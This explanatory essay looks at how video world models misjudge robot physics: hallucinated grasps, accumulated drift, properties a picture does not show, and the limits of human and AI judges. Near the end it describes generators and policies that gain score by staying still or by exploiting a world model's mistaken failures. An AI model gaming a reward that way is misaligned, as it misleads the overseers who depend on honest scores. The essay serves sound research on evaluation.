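The physical errors that most clearly make generated video differ from real outcomes happen when the robot makes contact with objects. When Yin and colleagues replayed real actions in world models trained on human-collected data, the most common failure was "hallucinated success", such as an object ending up in the gripper after a missed grasp. DeepMind's simulator had trouble with small objects, and in one clip a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, also found that their world model imitated the arm's movements well but had difficulty with objects.

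Hallucinated success helps weak policies most, because they miss more often. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared world models with a conventional simulator and fitted a line to the baseline model's results:

$$\text{predicted success}=0.919\times\text{true success}+0.087$$

On this line, a policy that always fails gets an estimated success rate of 8.7%, and one that succeeds half the time gets 54.7%. A policy that always succeeds gets about the right score. *GroundedDream* (2026) found the same pattern in two world models and notes that it narrows the gaps between policies' scores.

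The improved model in *DreamTrue* had a typical error of 7.1 percentage points, down from 12.9 for the baseline. Its average bias was only 0.42 points because overestimates for some combinations of policy and task cancelled out underestimates for others. An engineer can't apply one standard correction to every simulator, because DeepMind's predictions were too low, while those in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were slightly too high.

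Hallucinated success probably occurs because robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) tested this by altering successful actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early, and scoring from 0 to 100 how often the generated clips showed the failure. Extra training on demonstrations by a humanoid robot raised the smaller DreamDojo world model's score for completing ordinary tasks from 14 to 92, but its score for showing failures fell from 48.7 to 23.1. The larger version improved just as much on ordinary tasks, while its score for showing failures stayed at 12.8. According to *ProWorld* (2026), adding simulated failures to the training data reduces the problem.

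World models also tend to underestimate how much a small change in a scene affects a policy's success. Zhang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply. The seven world models they tested predicted too small a change in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by 20° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two world models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change and four predicted an improvement. Fresh runs in the conventional simulator reproduced the differences almost exactly, which suggests that choosing pairs with large differences did not exaggerate the effect much.

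### When an error too small to see matters

A one-metre fall at 60% of Earth's gravity lasts 0.13 seconds too long. This doesn't matter in a film if the audience accepts it, but a robot that learns to catch in a simulator with this error will miss.

Suppose a robot learns to close its gripper when the simulated ball has fallen a distance $h$, and the simulated gravity is a fraction $k$ of Earth's. By that moment, a real ball has fallen

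$$\frac{1}{2}g\left(\frac{2h}{kg}\right)=\frac{h}{k}$$

so the gripper misses it by $h(1/k-1)$. For a one-metre drop at 60% of Earth's gravity, the ball is already 67 cm below the gripper. If the gripper can tolerate an error of 5 cm, simulated gravity has to be at least 95% of Earth's. People probably can't see an error that small, since the smallest difference in speed they are thought to notice corresponds to about a 12% difference in gravity. At 88% of Earth's gravity, the robot would still miss by about 14 cm.

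The same error can also make the simulator rank policies in the wrong order, even when every clip looks fine. A policy that times real catches correctly would close the gripper too early in the slow simulator and fail, while a policy that is too slow for the real world could succeed.

For other tasks, an error in how fast things fall hardly matters. A robot that lowers a block onto a table before letting go doesn't depend on fall speed. A policy that keeps tracking the ball might also correct its timing, if it can react within a few hundredths of a second. The task therefore determines how much accuracy an overseer needs, and that standard can be stricter or looser than what people can see.

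### How errors build up over a long clip

World models usually generate a long clip in short segments, each of which continues from the frames before it, so an error in one segment carries into the next. If every segment shifts a cup by a distance $b$ in the same direction, the total shift after $n$ segments is $nb$. If the directions are random, the typical total is about $b\sqrt{n}$. After 25 segments, shifts of 2 mm add up to 5 cm in the first case and 1 cm in the second. Each shift could be too small to notice, but a total of 5 cm can be enough to determine whether a grasp succeeds.

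This drift may be hard to notice because the policy adjusts to it. The policy reaches for the cup in its new position and picks it up, so the clip shows an ordinary success even though the real cup would not be there.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far generated robot videos drift from real recordings over 40 seconds. One of its measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, falls as the pixel values of the two videos differ more. A drop of $d$ decibels means the average squared pixel error is $10^{d/10}$ times as large. The table compares the first and last eight seconds.

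| World model | First 8 seconds (dB) | Last 8 seconds (dB) | Growth in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 14.35 | 10.09 | 2.7 times |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 13.65 | 12.83 | 1.2 times |
| Wan 2.1 | 14.46 | 13.37 | 1.3 times |
| Wan 2.1 with memory | 19.82 | 17.41 | 1.7 times |

The version with memory keeps the first frame and a summary of earlier frames. Its error grew proportionally faster than plain Wan 2.1's, but was still lower at the end than any of the others' errors were at the start.

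Pixel error is a poor measure of physical accuracy because a change in brightness affects the whole picture, while a ball that falls too slowly affects only a small part of it.

*WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring physical drift. The researchers gave world models a series of commands, such as moving forward and then turning left, and used another program to recover the camera's path from the video. Scores for following the commands fell by 33 points out of 100 between the first command and the fourth or later ones. The researchers attribute this to position errors that compound with each step. The scores measure only the camera's movement, so they don't show whether errors in gravity or volume also grow.

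### Properties that a picture does not show

A judge who sees only the clip cannot detect some errors, however large. *PhysicsLENS* (October 2026) tested this with robot scenes in which the text prompt stated a property that the first frame did not show. A prompt might say that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses, or that a tape dispenser was extremely heavy. Four generators made 119 usable clips from such prompts.

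Annotators rated 47 of these clips as mostly or fully plausible, but 34 of the 47 (72%) did not show the stated property. In the molasses scene, all four generators produced a plausible pour that did not look thick. In one of these clips, the tea flowed like water, and the clip got the highest possible plausibility rating.

The 72% figure depends heavily on one generator. MAGI, which often left the robot almost motionless, produced 21 of the 34 plausible clips that ignored the property. Without MAGI, the figure falls to 50% (13 of 26). The opposite error was also common, with 15 of the 28 clips that followed the property being physically implausible in some other way. In one, the heavy tape dispenser correctly stayed still, but the robot's hand passed through it.

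People could tell that the property was missing once they knew what to look for, since annotators who had the prompt made that judgement too. The judgement is harder for an overseer who sees only the video. A clip of tea pouring like water is correct if the prompt was for ordinary tea, but wrong if it was for tea that pours like molasses. An overseer who doesn't know which was requested must flag the clip equally often in both cases, so Youden's J is zero however well they can see the video.

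Giving the overseer the prompt helps only if the prompt is specific enough. From the word "thick", an overseer can rule out a watery pour but can't tell how many seconds the cup should take to fill. A robot needs that number to stop pouring at the right moment.

### What current judges measure

*WBench* is a good example of how researchers now check the physics of world models. Its plausibility scorer is a vision-language model that Ying and colleagues trained on experts' ratings. It checks each clip for distorted shapes, objects that pass through one another and unnatural bending, then rates the clip from 1 to 5. The researchers convert these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, on which the 20 world models they tested scored between 54.0 and 64.8.

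To validate the benchmark's scores, 400 people compared pairs of clips. On each of ten aspects, the ranking of models based on people's choices had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the automatic ranking. Each ranking covered only four to six models, and rank correlations provide little information about single clips.

The benchmark's physics scores also correlated with its video quality scores, at 0.84. Ying and colleagues conclude that broad training makes a generator better at both. But a scorer that mistakes attractive video for correct physics would produce the same correlation. This explanation is plausible because generators with nearly equal visual quality differed widely on the two-ball test and similar measurements. Ying and colleagues also warn that AI judges may be less reliable for subtle effects.

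Ma and colleagues trained another judge, which gave the same score as people for 87.8% of more than 5,000 robot videos. The scores run from 0 to 3 and combine whether the outcome is right with how good the video looks. This agreement is impressive, but human scores can't reveal errors that people miss. The judge also receives only two frames per second, so a one-metre fall can start and finish between frames.

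When an untrained judge was asked specifically about contact, friction and inertia, its scores had a correlation of -0.11 with the human scores across the world models, so they were useless for finding the better simulators. Measures of visual quality had an average correlation of 0.78 with the human scores, partly because visual quality also raises scores on the human scale.

### Reviewing 1,000 clips

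Suppose an engineer has 1,000 generated clips, 100 of which contain a physical violation, and a reviewer flags 64% of the clips with violations and 31% of the rest. In a study of physical scenes by Shi and colleagues, people called generated and real clips "AI-generated" at those rates. The rates are only a stand-in here, because the study did not ask about violations.

The reviewer catches 64 of the 100 faulty clips but wrongly flags 279 of the 900 good ones, so the engineer throws away almost a third of the good clips. Of the 657 clips the reviewer approves, 36 are faulty, or 5.5%, compared with 10% before the review.

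Adding two more reviewers seems an obvious improvement. If the three make independent mistakes and each has hit rate $p$, the chance that at least two flag a faulty clip is

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)=0.262+0.442\approx0.70$$

A majority vote would then catch 70 faulty clips instead of 64, and the same formula gives 206 false alarms instead of 279.

But suppose 44 of the 100 faults are invisible to everyone, such as slightly slow falls. Reviewers flag these clips 31% of the time, the same rate as for clips without faults. They flag clips with the 56 visible faults 90% of the time. A single reviewer still catches $0.9\times56+0.31\times44\approx64$ faulty clips, so we can't tell from the overall hit rate that there are two kinds of error. The table shows what happens with more reviewers.

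| Flag a clip if | Sound clips flagged | Faulty clips approved, independent mistakes | Faulty clips approved, 44 invisible faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer objects | 279 | 36 (5.5% of approved clips) | 36 (5.5%) |
| Two of three object | 206 | 30 (4.1%) | 36 (4.9%) |
| Any of three objects | 604 | 5 (1.6%) | 15 (4.7%) |

When faults are invisible, the majority vote raises fewer false alarms than a single reviewer but catches no more faulty clips. It catches a few more of the visible faults and, by chance, flags fewer of the invisible ones. If one objection is enough to reject a clip, reviewers reject more faulty clips but also two thirds of the sound ones.

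No voting rule can get the faulty share of approved clips below 4.7%. These reviewers can't distinguish the 44 clips with subtle faults from the 900 fault-free clips, and 44 is 4.7% of 944. Discarding more clips removes both kinds in the same proportion. Adding reviewers, human or AI, would lower this limit only if some of them flagged clips with subtle faults more often than fault-free ones.

### When a judge's score becomes a training reward

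Developers can also use a judge to improve a generator. The generator makes several versions of a clip, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring versions more likely. This reduces only the errors that lower the score.

If a judge gives full marks to any fall at 60% of Earth's gravity or more, a generator whose objects fall at 20% will score higher as its falls speed up, so training will push it towards 60%. Above 60%, the score stops changing, so the reward no longer pushes gravity towards the correct value. Every fall might then pass the judge but be far too slow for the catching robot. If the judge prefers light objects to fall slowly, as the students in Padova did, training could even make a correct generator worse.

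Training can also make the judge less effective as a check. Suppose it removes 90% of the 56 visible faults in the previous example and leaves the 44 invisible ones. The generator now makes about 50 faulty clips per 1,000 instead of 100. But the same reviewer's hit rate drops from 64% to 38%, because most of the remaining faults are invisible. About 31 faulty clips still pass, compared with 36 before. An engineer who assumed the hit rate was still 64% would think only 18 had passed.

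A generator can also raise its score by avoiding difficult events. MAGI, which often kept its robot nearly still, completed only 6.7% of the tasks in the hidden-property test of *PhysicsLENS* but had the highest average plausibility, 3.1 out of 4. Ma and colleagues found that a completely static video can score well on measures of visual stability. A reward based only on plausibility would encourage generators to avoid difficult events.

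The experiment by Yin and colleagues shows a similar problem in robots. They trained policies by trial and error inside two world models, rewarding progress on the task, then tested the policies on a real robot. One world model had learned from 30 hours of a robot playing with objects, including many slips and missed grasps. Training in it improved real-world success by up to 65%. The other had learned from human demonstrations, and training in it produced smaller, unstable gains. The policy began to exploit failures that this world model showed incorrectly, and real-world success fell.

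Without the real robot as an independent measurement, progress inside the second world model could have looked genuine. This is only indirect evidence about judges of physics, because the reward scored the robot's progress and trained a policy, not a video generator. The results from Yang and colleagues support the same conclusion, since DreamDojo got much better at the tasks in its extra training while the smaller version got worse at showing failures.

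Developers could instead reward measured motion, as in NewtonRewards, a 2025 method by Le and colleagues that *PhysicsLENS* cites. A measured reward can keep pushing the generator's gravity towards the right value after falls start to look natural. But it covers only what the program measures, so a ball could fall at the right rate and then sink into the floor. A fair check of the trained generator would use a measurement that was not part of the reward, such as the two-ball test for a generator trained on single falls.

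### Where human review is enough

In films, games and advertising, correcting an object that falls too slowly would cost money and improve nothing if the audience accepts the fall as it is. Some physically correct motion might even look worse.

Human review can also be good enough for robots when the important failures are large. In the example above, a majority of three reviewers would catch 97% of the visible faults. The results on people walking through walls suggest that recent AI judges can take over some of this work. In many household tasks, the robot moves slowly and keeps hold of the object, so errors in gravity are unlikely to affect the outcome.

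DeepMind's results support this view. People scored short clips by eye well enough to rank the eight policies, even though the simulator sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. Tests on real robots are also slow. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 runs, whereas Jeon and Ye could evaluate eight policies with 100 hours of computing on a single graphics processor. It is sensible to save time by discarding the worst policies in an imperfect simulator and testing the rest on real robots.

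Generated video is also useful for finding dangerous behaviour. In one of DeepMind's generated clips, someone asks the robot to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touches a person's hand. In another, the robot closes a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. A reviewer can spot such events without judging exact timing, and a false alarm only leads to one more test. A clip in which the robot seems safe is much weaker evidence, because the world model may show a success where the real robot would make a dangerous mistake.
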